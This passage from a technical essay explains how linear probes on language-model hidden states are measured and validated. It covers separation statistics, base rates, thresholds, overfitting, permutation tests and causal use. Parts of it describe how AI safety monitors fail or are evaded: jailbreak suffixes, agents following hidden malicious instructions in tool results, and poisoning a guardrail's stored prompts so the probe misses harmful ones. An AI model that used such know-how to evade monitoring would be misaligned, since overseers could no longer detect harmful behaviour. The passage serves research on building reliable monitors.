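| 4,000 | 0.997 | 0.014 | 71 | 0.983 | 0.99 |
| 5,000 | 0.998 | 0.008 | 125 | 0.990 | above 0.99 |
| 6,000 | 0.999 | 0.021 | 48 | 0.978 | above 0.99 |

Between steps 3,000 and 5,000, the ratio grew tenfold while F1 rose by about 0.03. Over the next 1,000 steps, the ratio fell by more than half, although F1 stayed above 0.99 and the difference between the means barely changed. The whole drop comes from a rise of 0.013 in the denominator, though LoganResearch attributes it to overfitting and picks step 5,000 as the best version. Rounding also matters at this scale, since a mean risk reported as 0.008 could be anywhere from 0.0075 to 0.0085, which would put the ratio between 117 and 133.

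The accuracy figures on the card that gives the CSR formula make it very unlikely that 125 is also the CSR. Napolitano reports a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.91 for the repetition detector at a threshold of 0.70. If the two classes are the same size, the detector falsely flags about 5.8% of non-repeating tokens. If the scores are also normally distributed with equal scatter in both classes, d-prime is about 2.9 and the CSR is about 2.1.

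A CSR of 125 isn't possible for any other shape of distribution either, if the classes are balanced. At most 1/(1 + k²) of any distribution can lie k or more standard deviations below its mean (Cantelli's inequality), and the same limit applies above the mean. Since 9% of the repeating tokens fall below the threshold, their mean can be at most 3.2 standard deviations above the threshold. Since 5.8% of the other tokens fall above the threshold, their mean can be at most 4.0 standard deviations below it. Together, these limits allow a CSR of at most √(3.2² + 4.0²), or about 5.1. To reach 125 with the same precision and recall, repeating tokens would have to make up fewer than one example in 900. The argument also holds for any increasing rescaling of the risk score, because the threshold moves with the score.

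The other three detectors on the card have the same problem to a lesser degree. The last column gives the CSR that their precision and recall imply, assuming balanced classes and normally distributed scores with equal scatter in each class.

| Detector | Reported CSR | Precision | Recall | Implied CSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition | 125 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 2.1 |
| Verbosity | 2.1 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.8 |
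| Hedging | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.6 |
| Sycophancy | 1.2 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.3 |

A CSR of 1.2 should allow about 80% balanced accuracy. The sycophancy detector's precision and recall imply about 58%, which is not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

The figure of 125 was most likely always a ratio of mean risks. Dividing 0.998 by 0.008 gives 124.75, and a preprint record for the method, *Predicting and Suppressing Repetitive Degeneration in Language Models via Hidden-State Risk Estimation* (2026), describes 125× as the separation between predicted risks. The record for *Adaptive Repetition Controller (ARC)* calls the same number a "class separation ratio". The record for *Adaptive Repetition Suppression in Language Models via Learned Risk Prediction* gives up to 80×, with the same F1 of more than 0.96.

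LoganResearch's *CF-HoT Weights* adds a third definition, Fisher's discriminant ratio, but still lists 125 for repetition. That number can't be both the CSR and the Fisher ratio, because a Fisher ratio of 125 would be a CSR of about 11. The page also lists hedging at 168× and verbosity at 272×, up from 1.5× and 2.1×, though new training may account for some of the increase. Seven of its 12 scores for other behaviours are exactly 999×, which looks like a cap on a ratio whose denominator was almost zero.

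The training task is another reason for caution. LoganResearch trained the repetition detector on Wikipedia text to predict whether the current token would appear again within the next 32 tokens. Commas and words like "the" usually reappear that soon, while most rare words don't. A detector could therefore score well by recognising common tokens, without finding any internal sign that the model is about to get stuck in a loop.

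None of this is evidence about whether the model uses a direction, and *Adaptive Repetition Controller (ARC)* wouldn't answer that question even if its numbers were sound. In the code for LoganResearch's *ARC-8B*, each detector passes the 16 compressed numbers through two nonlinear layers. A detector's success therefore doesn't establish that any single direction separates the classes, although the ARC record describes repetition-prone states as linearly separable.

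The intervention doesn't act on the hidden state either. When the risk exceeds 0.70, the code subtracts 5 from the score of every token that appeared in the last 32 positions, just before sampling the next token. This cuts each penalised token's odds relative to an unpenalised one by a factor of about 150. Napolitano reports that repetition fell from 23.4% to 2.1% across 500 prompts, but a penalty that large on recent tokens would reduce repetition whatever the model computed internally. *CF-HoT*, the corrected technical reference for the system, confirms that it acts on token scores, not the model's attention.

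### Why no band is universal

Biologists have used the CSR formula for years under another name, the strictly standardised mean difference. In RNA-interference screens, they switch off many genes and observe the effect on cells. Each plate of samples includes positive controls, where the effect is known, and negative controls, where there should be none. If the two kinds of control aren't far enough apart on this statistic, the plate fails quality control.

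The pass mark depends on the experiment. *Systematic high-content genome-wide RNAi screens of endothelial cell migration and morphology* accepts plates at 1 or above, because its positive controls should have only a moderate effect. *High-throughput RNAi screen for essential genes and drug synergistic combinations* uses strong controls and requires 3. *Nucleolar Relocalization of RBM14 by Influenza A Virus NS1 Protein* requires more than 3, and the experiment was repeated when a plate fell short. The plates that passed in the first two screens averaged between 3.6 and 4.2, far below 10, even though their controls were chosen to be easy to tell apart.

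Probing studies vary at least as much in how easy the comparison is. A probe that separates chemistry questions from geography questions should have a very high CSR. A CSR of 1 on closely matched pushback conversations could be more interesting. The text baselines described earlier are useful for comparison, since the conversion table applies to their scores too. Some studies use a minimum AUROC of 0.70, which corresponds to a CSR of about 0.52.

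Separation values computed on a score also can't be compared with values computed on whole hidden states. In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu studied how Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct responded to harmful requests with an added suffix designed to make it comply. Xu measured the separation between refusals and harmful replies with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the class averages divided by the total scatter of the two classes, which resembles the Fisher ratio. It was 0.275 at the best layer, and Xu's detector had an AUROC of 0.960 on test examples. For a score, a Fisher ratio of 0.275 would correspond to a CSR of 0.52 and an AUROC of only about 0.70.

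The two figures are compatible. The signal-to-noise ratio counts scatter across the entire hidden state, including scatter unrelated to refusal, most of which a good detector can ignore. Xu's detector also compared each example with its nearest neighbours in the training data instead of with the class averages, so it could use differences in shape between the classes that the ratio misses.

### Rare behaviours

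In Xu's test, the same detector did much worse on measures that depend on a threshold, with an F1 of only 0.481. This is mostly because the test set had only 14 harmful replies and 226 refusals, though Xu attributes it to the scatter of the harmful replies. The F1 and the reported accuracy of 88.3% together imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 harmful replies and raised 27 false alarms, so only 13 of its 40 alarms were correct. With equal numbers in each class and the same error rates, about 89% of alarms would have been correct, and the F1 would have been about 0.91.

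Plain accuracy is misleading here because a detector that labelled every reply a refusal would have been right 94.2% of the time without identifying any of the replies that weren't refusals.

The share of examples that are positive is the base rate. AUROC, CSR and balanced accuracy don't depend on it, so they are good for comparing probes across datasets, but an operator can't use them alone to work out how many alarms will be real. For example, suppose a probe has a CSR of 2 and one conversation in 1,000 contains the behaviour, or 100 in 100,000. At a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe detects 69 of those 100. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900 conversations, or 999, so about 6.5% of its 1,068 alarms are real.

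The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates, still at 1% false alarms.

| Base rate | Share of alarms that are real, CSR 2 | Share of alarms that are real, CSR 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 88% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 41% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.5% | 8.9% |

For rare behaviour, better separation helps little unless the threshold also becomes stricter. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a base rate of one in 1,000, the probe with a CSR of 3 detects 88% of positives, and 47% of its alarms are real. With a CSR of 2, the figures are 40% and 28%. These numbers depend on the far tail of the negative scores, where the normal approximation is least reliable, so a researcher would need thousands of negative examples to check them.

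Whether 6.5% is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm blocks the user's request, 999 people in 100,000 would lose a legitimate answer to stop 69 harmful ones. If it sends the conversation to a slower and more accurate check, the probe cuts that check's workload by 99% while keeping most of the real cases. Low cost is a strong reason to use probes this way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports probes that outperformed language models as classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Its performance measure gives the most weight to false positives.

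### What a detector needs besides separation

If people will read a probe's output as a probability, it has to be calibrated, meaning that among cases with an output of 0.9, about 90% are positive. A probe trained on equal numbers of each class will be miscalibrated wherever the behaviour is rare. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 when the classes are balanced. If only one case in 1,000 is positive, the odds become 9 to 999, and the probability is about 0.9%. Correcting for the base rate doesn't change the order of the scores, so you can't tell from the AUROC that the correction is needed.

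An alarm also needs a threshold, which the operator has to choose without looking at the test labels. Suppose the operator sets it at the highest score among m independent negative examples. The true false-alarm rate can exceed 5% only if all m negatives miss the top 5% of the distribution, which has probability 0.95 to the power m. Gao calculates that it takes 59 negatives to bring that probability below 5%. The same reasoning gives 299 negatives for a false-alarm rate of 1%. In one of Gao's experiments, on an agent that operates web applications, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent negatives. Even a 10% limit would have needed 29, so Gao set no threshold.

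The examples have to be independent at the level the operator cares about, which may be whole tasks rather than individual attempts. If an agent makes ten independent attempts at a task and each safe attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Gao tested monitors on an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, which read tool results containing hidden malicious instructions and tried each task ten times. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts. At a threshold intended to keep false alarms to 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the malicious instructions at least once. Two other monitors, with thresholds intended for 10% false alarms, had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test set.

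Even a well-chosen threshold can stop working when the model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set thresholds that flagged 1% of benign ones. They then replaced the model with an updated version but kept the same probes and thresholds. Across 18 tests on public models, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

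If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order of the examples stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But more benign prompts now exceed the old threshold. If their scores are normally distributed, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations would raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%. Shire and Kim found that real updates change the spread of the scores as well as the average, and that both are needed to predict the new rate.

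A check based on AUROC therefore misses nearly all of these failures. In the first half of the study, which also covered other layers of the models, it flagged only 1.9% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. Shire and Kim also tested a check that runs stored benign prompts through the new model and estimates the false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of the prompts' scores. This check caught 91.8% of the failures and correctly passed 89.8% of the other cases.

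Choosing a new threshold from the stored benign prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without new labels. But the probe then becomes vulnerable to tampering with the stored prompts. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. An attacker who replaces ten of them with harmful prompts that score very highly can push the threshold above the scores of almost all the prompts the probe should catch. When Shire and Kim tried this, the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

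## Checking that the separation holds on new data

A separation statistic means little if the researcher computes it on the same examples used to find the direction. When there are far more coordinates than examples, some direction will separate almost any two groups, even two random halves of the same class.

### Why separation is easy in thousands of dimensions

A linear probe can perfectly separate its training examples even when their labels are random. Suppose half of 400 conversations are labelled positive at random and the rest negative. A probe on a 4,096-dimensional hidden state has 4,097 parameters, one weight per coordinate plus a constant. Requiring a score of exactly 1 for every positive example and 0 for every negative one gives 400 equations with 4,097 unknowns, which nearly always have a solution. The same is true of any labelling of up to d + 1 points in d dimensions, provided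 that the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on).

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many labellings of a set of points a linear boundary can separate, and *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives his formula. If the boundary has to pass through the origin, N points in general position in d dimensions have 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)] separable labellings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Allowing the probe a constant has the same effect as adding one dimension. In two dimensions, a probe with a constant can separate all 8 labellings of three points and 14 of the 16 labellings of four. In 4,096 dimensions, it can separate every labelling of 4,097 points and half of all labellings of 8,194.

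In the example with 400 conversations, all scores within a class are identical. This is an extreme case of what *diproperm* (2020), a paper on a statistics package, calls data piling. The scatter is zero, so the CSR is infinite even though the labels are random.

### A worked example with no real difference

The mean difference also exaggerates the separation between the classes, even though it isn't chosen to separate the training examples perfectly. Suppose the 4,096 coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and both classes have 200 examples drawn from the same distribution. In any one coordinate, each class average has a variance of 1/200, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2/200 = 0.01. Over 4,096 coordinates, the squared differences add up to about 40.96, so the vector from one average to the other has a length of about √40.96 = 6.4.

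The gap between the two classes' mean scores along that vector equals the vector's length, and the scores in each class have a standard deviation of about 1. On the training examples, d-prime is therefore 6.4, CSR is about 4.5 and AUROC is almost exactly 1, but the expected gap on new examples is zero.

With n examples per class, the spurious gap is √(2d/n) standard deviations, which shrinks slowly as n grows. It is still 2.0 with 2,000 examples per class, and reducing it to 0.5 takes about 33,000. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, demonstrated the effect by drawing two samples of 50 from one 1,000-dimensional normal distribution, for which the formula gives a gap of 6.3 standard deviations. Their linear classifier, a relative of the support vector machine, separated the samples very well.

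The spurious gap can also hide a real one. If the classes differ by 2 standard deviations along some direction, the training gap in the 4,096-dimensional example rises only from 6.4 to 6.7. On new data, the estimated direction has a gap of about 0.6 and an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.92 for the true direction, because most of the estimated vector is noise. A low score on new data can mean that the classes hardly differ or that the training set is too small. Retraining on a quarter, a half and all of the data helps to distinguish the two, because the score will still be rising as data is added if the training set is too small.

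### Why real hidden states inflate less

Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) measured this with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much variance they hold. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the first 240 of the 4,096 components held half of the variance, the first 727 held 70% and the first 2,051 held 90%. In the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, the first component alone held at least 90%.

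The class averages are noisiest in the directions where the hidden states vary most, so the estimated mean difference is biased towards those directions. But the scores also vary most there, which makes the spurious gap smaller when measured in standard deviations. To account for this, the formula uses an effective number of dimensions in place of d, equal to the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. This is 4,096 if all the variances are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero.

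Li and Subramani's counts imply that the Llama layer has at most about 860 effective dimensions. With 200 examples per class and no real difference between the classes, the gap would then be at most about 2.9 standard deviations. That is less than half of 6.4, but it could still produce a training AUROC of 0.98. For the Pythia layer, the gap would be only about 0.1 standard deviations.

Other probes, such as the Fisher discriminant and logistic regression, lack this protection because they can put large weights on directions with little variance. Cover's formula doesn't depend on variance either. It implies that most labellings of points in general position stop being separable once the number of points exceeds twice the number of dimensions, and a component that holds a millionth of the variance counts as a full dimension. The number of dimensions falls only if the data have no variance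 in some directions. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's theory to that case. If the data consist of several lower-dimensional pieces, the limit is twice the number of dimensions spanned by the smallest piece.

### Splitting by question

Researchers can check that the separation holds on new data by finding the direction on one set of examples and computing the statistic on another, but the two sets have to be independent. Suppose a pushback study combines 100 questions with ten objections each, and the model tends to abandon its answers to the same questions whatever the objection. If the researcher splits the 1,000 conversations at random, nearly every question will appear in both sets. The probe can then do well on the test conversations by identifying the question. Putting all ten conversations about a question in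 the same set prevents this.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, faced an extreme version of the problem, with 1.77 million hidden states from only 9,120 questions at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They had the model reason in writing, then took the hidden state at each token of the reasoning and inserted it into a run where the model had to answer immediately. States that led to a correct answer formed one class, and the rest the other. They divided the questions in each of 25 tasks into five groups, called folds, and scored each fold with a probe trained on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.84.

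They also tested each probe on the other tasks. The average AUROC was 0.71 when the training and test tasks called for the same type of reasoning and 0.65 when they didn't. All three figures come from new questions, so a study should choose the split that matches its claim. A study that claims a direction works beyond one benchmark should hold out whole benchmarks.

### Keeping every choice inside the training part

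Any choice that depends on the labels is part of the fitting, including the layer, the token position and the strength of regularisation (the penalty on large weights). If a researcher tries eight penalties and keeps the one with the best test score, the test set has helped to choose the probe. Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided this by nesting one cross-validation inside another:

1. Set one fold aside.
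2. For each of eight penalties, train on three of the remaining folds and compute the AUROC on the fourth, until each of the four has had a turn.
3. Retrain on all four folds with the penalty that had the best average.
4. Score the fold set aside in step 1, then start again with the next fold.

They rescaled each coordinate by its mean and standard deviation, computed only from that round's training set. They balanced the two classes for training but tested on all the states in their natural proportions.

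You can choose the layer in step 2, along with the penalty. Mehrafarin and Konstas instead reported the middle of three late layers and listed the results for all three. In Llama the averages were 0.819, 0.836 and 0.838, so picking the best layer would have raised the reported average by only 0.002.

They pooled the scores from all five probes before computing the AUROC. Pooling is riskier for the CSR, because the five probes may differ in scale and offset, which adds scatter unrelated to the classes. It's safer to compute the CSR in each fold and average the results.

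Cross-validation can't correct for decisions researchers make after seeing its results, such as redefining a label or dropping an awkward group of questions. To account for these decisions, they need a final test set, chosen by question at the start and used once.

### Uncertainty about the score and the direction

Treating conversations about the same question as independent also makes the result look more precise than it is. Suppose the test set has 100 questions with ten conversations each, all ten have the same label, and the scores within a question have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of a class's mean score is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times what it would be if the conversations were independent, so the 1,000 conversations give about as much precision as 182 independent ones.

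A bootstrap over questions takes this into account. The researcher draws 100 questions at random from the 100 in the test set, with repeats allowed, and includes all ten of a question's conversations each time it is drawn. After computing the statistic on a few thousand of these samples, the researcher reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. This range shows how much the result depends on the test questions for a fixed probe. Barez and colleagues recommend also repeating the analysis with different random seeds and data splits, which shows how much the training data matter.

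A probe's AUROC can stay stable across datasets while its direction changes. In the earlier example with a real difference of 2 standard deviations, a second team with its own 400 examples would also expect an AUROC of about 0.66, but the cosine similarity between the two teams' directions would be only about 0.09, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the five versions of each Llama probe and found a median cosine of 0.82 between the two least similar, although any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions. Researchers who plan to steer along a direction or remove it should report this similarity as well as the AUROC.

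### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates how much separation the whole procedure would produce if the labels were meaningless. The researcher shuffles the labels, finds a new direction, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this, say, 999 times. If none of the shuffled results is as large as the real one, p = 0.001. Finding a new direction each time is essential because the original direction was fitted to the original labels. When Wei and colleagues ran this test on their two samples of noise, the gap with the real labels was well within the range of gaps with shuffled labels.

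In a pushback study, the researcher should shuffle the labels within each question. If the model gave up in three of the ten conversations about a question, each shuffle picks three of those ten at random. A probe that only detects which questions are hard will then do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. If all ten conversations about a question have the same label, shuffling them changes nothing, and the researcher has to swap labels between whole questions, which can't distinguish the behaviour from the difficulty of the question.

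States from earlier positions in the reasoning lead to the correct answer more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the shuffled labels averaged an AUROC of 0.55 in Llama, so position explains little of the original 0.84. But the shuffle also moved labels between questions, so it couldn't show whether a probe had mostly learned to recognise easy questions. Shuffling labels within each question would test that.

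The choice of statistic also affects the test's result. Wei and colleagues compared two 1,000-dimensional samples with the same true mean but different distributions, one normal and one with heavier tails. The gap between the mean scores was not unusual compared with the shuffled results, but the gap divided by its standard error was significant. The CSR also divides by the scatter, so on training examples it could produce a low p-value for classes that differ only in spread. Computing it on held-out examples largely avoids this, because the expected gap there is zero if the true means are equal.

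### Searching many layers or heads

Some studies train a separate probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units within an attention component, and report the best. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, none of which carries information about the behaviour, and each probe is tested on 50 held-out examples per class. Each probe's AUROC will vary by chance around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.058. If the heads are independent, the best will reach about 0.69, just short of the 0.70 minimum mentioned earlier.

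To correct for this, the researcher repeats the whole search after every shuffle and records only the highest AUROC. The highest AUROC on the real labels has to exceed these shuffled maxima. This works even when the heads are correlated, and 999 shuffles are enough. Multiplying each head's p-value by 1,024 is also valid, but it takes at least 20,479 shuffles for any head to be significant at the 5% level. A third option is to choose the head on the training questions and test only that head on the final test set, which needs no correction.

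Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the trend across layers as well as the peak. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers should usually give similar results, and an isolated spike is suspect.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can do well on held-out data by memorising something that recurs in the new examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes that predicted parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. Most words in a new sentence also appear in the training sentences, so a probe could do well by memorising each word's usual part of speech.

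The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network used most of its extra capacity to memorise words.

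Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher on the second, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps the probe predict both real and random tags.

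Belinkov notes that it's less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences. For pushback, a researcher could give each wording of the objection a random label and use the same label across all questions. If a probe can predict these labels on new questions, it can identify the wording, and it might also be relying on the wording when it predicts the behaviour.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. This objection affects how we interpret Li and Subramani's results. In most languages, selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for predicting a word's grammatical form but near zero for predicting its dictionary form, even though linear probes on early layers were 80% to 100% accurate.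 They conclude that models memorise dictionary forms. But a word nearly always has the same dictionary form, so the real task rewards memorisation almost as much as the control does, and we should expect low selectivity.

A second objection is that control accuracy depends on the model's hidden states as well as on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by repeating the control task on a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset parameters. They compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, which learns vectors to place before the text and reads the tag from GPT-2's next-token prediction.

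| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Random tags, reset GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 35.76% |
| Neural network probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 45.71% |
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 7.66% |

Resetting GPT-2 lowered control accuracy for all three methods, so control accuracy doesn't measure only the probe's ability to memorise. For prompting, it fell almost to the 6.58% achieved by always guessing the most common tag. Prompting has the lowest selectivity in the table, yet it also had the lowest accuracy on the real tags with the reset model, at 13.14% against 38.84% for the linear probe. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the model. It's still useful for comparing probes on the same hidden states, but a difference between two layers or two models may only reflect how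 easily a probe can identify words from each.

### What a passed check establishes

If a probe passes these checks, the association it found between the hidden state and the label also holds in new examples of the same kind. That association may still come from a confound that the new examples share. It is also only a correlation, so it doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

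## Why a well-separated direction may have no causal role

A model's activations can contain a direction that predicts its behaviour almost perfectly but that no later layer uses. A probe that finds this direction will also predict behaviour accurately on new data, but changing the activations along it will have no effect on the reply.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, a and b. Across conversations, a follows a standard normal distribution, and the later layers use only its sign. The model gives up its answer when a is positive and keeps it when a is negative. An earlier layer also writes a copy of the outcome into b, as +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but no later layer uses b.

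The average of a is 0.80 in conversations where the model gives up and −0.80 where it holds, with a standard deviation of 0.60 within each class. That makes d-prime 2.65 and the CSR 1.87. Along b, the gap between the class averages is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so d-prime is 20 and the CSR is 14. The coordinates are independent within each class, so the Fisher discriminant weights each one by its gap divided by its variance, which is about 4.4 for a and 200 for b.

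Ranking the two coordinates by the effect of intervening on them gives the opposite order. Setting b to zero in every conversation changes no replies, while reversing the sign of a flips all of them.

A direction can also affect the model's behaviour without separating the classes. Suppose the later layers use the sign of a + c, where c is a third coordinate that is zero in every conversation the researcher collected. Perhaps c responds to threats from the user, and none of the objections contained one. The classes don't differ along c, but raising c to 3 would make the model give up 99.9% of the time. The table compares the directions, using a push of length 1 for each. Without a push, the model gives up in 50% of conversations.

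| Direction | d-prime | CSR | Share giving up after the push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 2.65 | 1.87 | 84% |
| b | 20 | 14.1 | 50% |
| Fisher discriminant of a and b | 20.2 | 14.3 | 51% |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 4.7 | 73% |
| c | undefined (no gap, no scatter) | undefined | 84% |

The first four directions all have an AUROC of 1.000, so AUROC can't distinguish the coordinate that controls the reply from the copy. The CSR distinguishes them, but it ranks the copy higher because the copy is less noisy. The mean difference steers fairly well only because it points partly along *a*.

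A probe on b would still be a good detector as long as nobody intervenes. If someone steers the model by changing a after the model has written the copy, b still shows what the model would have done without the steering. Steering along c can also mislead the researcher, because it works even though c had no part in any of the replies they were trying to explain.

### Properties that a model stores without needing them

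Real networks store information that their task doesn't require. The experiment in Belinkov's review comes from *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the judgement. They made two similar versions, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

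They compared these networks with others trained on the same amount of ordinary data, then tested how well a probe could recover each property from sentences where that property varied. The table gives the results for one design, a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its hidden states. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Word vectors at the start | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
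| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Pretrained | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| Property held constant | Pretrained | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| Ordinary | Random | 63.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Property held constant | Random | 63.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, which already reflected tense and number before training began. But the probes did better than chance even when the word vectors started random.

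Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the property was noise. They trained the network to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. A probe identified the strings that contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance. Training does little to remove information that doesn't hurt performance, but networks with smaller hidden states stored less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason it survives.

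These probes were small neural networks rather than linear ones. The study also didn't intervene on the hidden states, so it shows that the task didn't need the property, which is slightly weaker than showing that the network ignored it. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond accidentally to tense when given a present-tense one.

Linear probes can also miss information that a network uses. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear output layer in place of the linear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%, so most of the information the output layer used was not available in linear form. The linear probe did succeed in some training runs, where the network had arranged the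 numbers in a circle.

Ordinary language models have a linear output layer, and their attention components copy information between positions with a linear map. Saurez and colleagues argue that any feature the model passes through these parts must lie in a fixed set of directions, which would explain why linear probes work so often. But their theorem assumes that a linear readout can recover the feature, so it doesn't cover features that the feed-forward components combine nonlinearly. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a property.

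### Filters and patterns

Even when a probe detects a signal that the model uses, its weights may point somewhere else. Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and treated the largest weights as a map of where the activity was. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why this goes wrong with an example of two measurement channels:

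- x₁ = signal + noise
- x₂ = noise

The noise, perhaps a heartbeat, is the same in both channels. The best way to recover the signal is to compute x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise exactly. This gives the two channels weights of 1 and −1, equal in size, although x₂ contains no signal.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights (1, −1) a filter because they extract the signal. The corresponding pattern, (1, 0), describes how the channels change when the signal changes. A probe's weights are also a filter, so imitating a change in the signal requires moving the state along the pattern, not along the weights. Moving along the weights, by adding 1 to x₁ and subtracting 1 from x₂, produces the state that would have occurred if the signal had risen by 2 and the noise had fallen by 1. If later layers respond to the noise as well, this move has an unintended side effect.

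An uninformative channel can even get the largest weight. In a second example, the class averages are 3 apart in x₁ and identical in x₂, but the two channels are negatively correlated within each class. The Fisher discriminant gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. This raises d-prime from 2.97 for x₁ alone to 4.63, because the scatter in x₂ partly cancels the scatter in x₁.

A filter's pattern is the filter multiplied by the covariance matrix of the data, which holds the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair. Each entry of the pattern is proportional to that coordinate's covariance with the probe's score. For the Fisher discriminant, the pattern is the mean difference, up to a scale factor. Sadeghi and Becker prove this in terms of hidden states. Let δ be the mean difference, S the covariance matrix within the classes, T the covariance matrix of all the data, and q the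 share of examples that are positive.

1. The Fisher discriminant is w = S⁻¹δ.
2. The data scatter within the classes and also because the class averages differ, so T = S + q(1 − q)δδᵀ.
3. Multiplying gives Tw = SS⁻¹δ + q(1 − q)δ(δᵀS⁻¹δ).
4. The first term is δ. In the second, δᵀS⁻¹δ is a single number, the squared d-prime of the Fisher discriminant, which we can call D².
5. Therefore Tw = [1 + q(1 − q)D²]δ.

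The factor in brackets is positive, so Tw points exactly along δ. This helps to explain why steering with the mean difference often works better than steering with the direction that best separates the classes. However, the proof requires S to be invertible. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, S is not invertible, and the pattern of a regularised probe matches the mean difference only approximately.

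Patterns are also easier to estimate than filters. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels and a known pattern. The weights of an unregularised logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern, while the patterns computed from the classifiers' weights had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. Regularisation raised the weights' correlation to at most 0.76.

Some researchers now use a different direction for each purpose. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the raw mean difference to trace which parts of a model build up a concept, but a Fisher-corrected direction to measure accuracy. This division is sensible, although the accuracy is then measured on a different vector from the one whose causes the study traces.

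A pattern still isn't evidence of causal use. It shows where the signal appears, which may include places that no later layer uses. Haufe and colleagues motivate their method with a surgeon who needs to know where to cut without damaging a brain function. In the toy model, the pattern of the Fisher discriminant is (1.6, 2), with its larger entry on b. Someone who used this pattern to decide what to remove would start with b, but removing b would change nothing.

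### Why many directions separate the classes equally well

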